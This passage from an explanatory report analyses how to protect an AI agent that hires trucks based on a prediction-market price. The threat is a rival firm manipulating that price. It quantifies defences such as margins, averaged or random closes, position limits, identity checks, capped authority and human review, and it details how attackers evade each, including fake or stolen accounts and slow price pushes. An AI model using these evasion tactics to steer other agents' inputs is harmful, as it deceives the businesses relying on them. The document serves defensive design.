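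A required margin costs the company money whenever the honest price falls inside it. If the true chance is 57%, the agent doesn't hire, even though hiring would save the company $1,500 on average. Averaged over the range from 54% to 60%, the cost is also about $1,500 per week.

The margin fails when the honest price comes close to the new threshold. In a week when the true chance is 59%, the trucking firm needs to push the price only one point, at an expected loss of about $50 even with b at 245,000. A margin therefore protects the company in most weeks, but not against an attacker who can choose the week.

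*Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about voting. In its model, a group gains nothing from coordinated manipulation until it exceeds a quorum, so raising the quorum means an attack needs more people. But the paper proves only that sufficiently small groups will be deterred, and does not show how small they must be.

### Making the attacker hold the price

To benefit from other traders' corrections, the agent can use a 24-hour average or the price at a randomly chosen moment in the last 24 hours. Rewritten in terms of the half-life, the earlier formula for steady corrections multiplies the attacker's expected loss by about

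1 + 1.39 × (length of window / half-life of a push)

If the test finds a half-life of six hours, the attacker's loss is about 6.5 times as large. With the ten-point margin, the required b then falls from 245,000 to about 37,000, and the worst-case subsidy falls to about $26,000. If prices recovered only as fast as they did in the first week of the Manifold experiment, the same window would add just 8% to the attacker's loss.

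A random close gives the same protection as an average against a manipulator who holds the price all day. A manipulator who holds it for six hours has a 25% chance of success under a random close. At b = 37,000, the six-hour attempt has an expected loss of about $1,800 and an expected benefit of $1,250, so it isn't worthwhile.

Both methods make the agent's information 12 hours old on average. Suppose real news raises the chance of a busy week from 50% to 70% six hours before the close. The 24-hour average reaches only 55%, so the agent doesn't hire and the company misses an expected saving of $8,000. With a random close, the chosen moment has a one-in-four chance of falling after the news, so the expected cost of the delay is $6,000.

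### Position limits

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* recommends considering position limits, which cap how much one trader may stake, because an attacker with a smaller share of the money causes a smaller price error. If 50 honest traders and one attacker all stake the maximum, the attacker has about 2% of the money. An attacker who then trades as though a busy week were certain, when its true chance is 50%, moves the price by only about one percentage point.

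Exchanges differ greatly in how much a trader can invest. The Iowa Electronic Markets allow each trader at most $500, while in 2024 Kalshi advertised trades of up to $7 million per contract, and up to $100 million for large institutions. Polymarket's main exchange has no binding limit.

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. In the example with 50 honest traders, five accounts are enough for a four-point push. In the delivery company's market with b = 37,000, pushing the price to 0.60 and holding it there for a day takes an outlay of about $34,000. With a $500 limit, the attacker would need 69 accounts, but verifying them all by phone would cost only $18, at 26 cents per code.

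Limits also restrict the people who correct prices. To maintain the six-hour half-life against that attack, honest traders would have to spend about $17,000 during the day, which takes at least 35 people each spending the full $500. If only ten people trade regularly, they will reach their limits before the day is over. The designer should therefore measure the half-life again after introducing a limit.

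Evidence conflicts on how much information a market loses when it limits each trader's stake. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Four market-based forecasters without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored 0.241 or more.

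Crane and Strumpf argue that a cap stops profit-motivated traders from setting the price. On Kalshi, traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to the politics of where they lived. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

But the Brier scores come from a single national race. They correspond to a Trump win probability of roughly 53% on PredictIt and 57% to 59% in the other markets, and one result can't show which of those probabilities was right.

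Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, found the opposite pattern in more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the same campaign. According to their summary, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges didn't all list the same questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a cap either.

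### Identity checks

The strength of a position limit depends on the check that stops one person from opening many accounts. Suppose the delivery company verifies identity documents, which raises an attacker's cost for an account that passes from 26 cents to $50. With a $500 limit, b can then fall to about 22,000, which lowers the worst-case subsidy to about $15,000. The attacker would need 41 accounts at a total cost of about $2,050 and would expect to lose roughly $3,000 on the trades, enough to cancel the $5,000 benefit.

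Stricter identity checks seem to raise the price of fake accounts. The University of Cambridge attributes the high price in Japan and Australia partly to rules that require photo identification. Stricter checks can also make penalties more credible. US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a reporting regime from the CFTC, their federal regulator, that starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

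Sweet (2026) reports in *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* that Kalshi scores new markets for the risk of insider trading and manipulation. In high-risk markets, it asks where customers work and bars those it presumes to be insiders. The delivery company could similarly bar employees of trucking firms, though a barred employee could ask a friend to trade.

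Identity checks fail when attackers buy or steal identities that pass. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler selling TikTok accounts that appeared to have passed China's national identity check. *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* (Torpey, 2026) reports that thieves had put 153 million driver's licences up for sale after a breach at an identity verification company.

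The checks can also create new vulnerabilities. Torpey describes a flaw at Polymarket's US exchange in July 2026 that affected nearly 500 users. Someone who tried to open an account with an existing trader's personal details got access to that trader's live account. An attacker who takes over established accounts gets their good records as well as their trading limits.

Document checks will not catch honest people who rent out their identities. The checks also discourage some of the traders who might correct a false price. For ratings, assigning raters at random makes each verified account less useful to an attacker.

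### Limiting what one signal may decide

Limiting the market's authority reduces the attacker's gain, whereas the other defences raise the attacker's cost. If the market can commit the company to only a fifth of the usual trucking job, the firm gains $1,000 instead of $5,000, and the required b also falls to a fifth.

The table adds one defence at a time. It assumes that the half-life stays at six hours from the third row onward.

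| Design | Required b | Worst-case weekly subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Closing price, four-point lead | 1,560,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Ten-point lead | 245,000 | $170,000 |
| 24-hour average or random close | 37,000 | $26,000 |
| $500 limit and identity checks | 22,000 | $15,000 |
| Market controls a fifth of the job | 4,400 | $3,100 |

The half-life assumption is less safe in the lower rows. Correcting a ten-point push earns other traders about $760 on average at b = 37,000, but only about $90 at b = 4,400. Some traders may stop watching for so little, so the designer should repeat the test at the chosen b before relying on the last row.

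Limited authority costs the company most when the market is right. If the true chance of a busy week is 70%, hiring for the full job would save $8,000 on average, but hiring for a fifth of it would save only $1,600. A person could approve the rest if someone is available in time.

The limit fails if many decisions depend on the same price. If five depots each let the market control a fifth of a job, manipulating the price once changes all five decisions, and the trucking firm's benefit is back to $5,000. The designer has to add up the benefit across every system that uses the signal, including systems that other companies run.

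Requiring a second signal to agree has a similar weakness. The company might hire only when its own demand forecast also predicts a busy week, but this adds little protection if the forecast uses the market price as an input, or if most traders copy the forecast.

Some questions shouldn't be used to steer an AI system. US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to the law firm Katten. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports the CFTC's warning about bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. One person can decide such an outcome, so even a deep market offers little protection. A designer can apply the exchanges' listing standard to any question before letting its answer steer an agent.

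### Human review of unusual moves

A reviewer can stop an attack that the other defences miss, if it looks unusual. If the delivery company's market behaves like those on Manifold, its price normally moves by about two points a day. A rule that sends any four-point move on the last day to a reviewer would produce about two false alarms a year. Real prices make large jumps more often than this calculation assumes, so the company should expect more than that.

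An attacker can avoid the alarm by raising the price slowly. Two points a day for five days reaches the ten-point lead without an unusual change on any day. This is expensive if other traders keep correcting the price, but costs little extra if they don't. A reviewer may also believe the price after a small push, as Manifold's traders may have.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the economist Rajiv Sethi, who had studied manipulation in prediction markets for years, suggested that it had probably raised Trump's price on Polymarket. He couldn't tell from the price alone, and according to Crane and Strumpf, he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. An agent that acts every Monday can't wait two weeks to find out, so reviewers need quick access to traders' identities and their positions in related markets.

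The company must also decide what the agent does during a review. If the agent doesn't hire, a rival who wants to keep the trucking firm out can buy enough contracts to trigger a review. If the agent keeps following the market, the trucking firm may get the job before anyone has looked at the trades. The safer choice is whichever action the company can most cheaply reverse, such as reserving the trucks with a small deposit.
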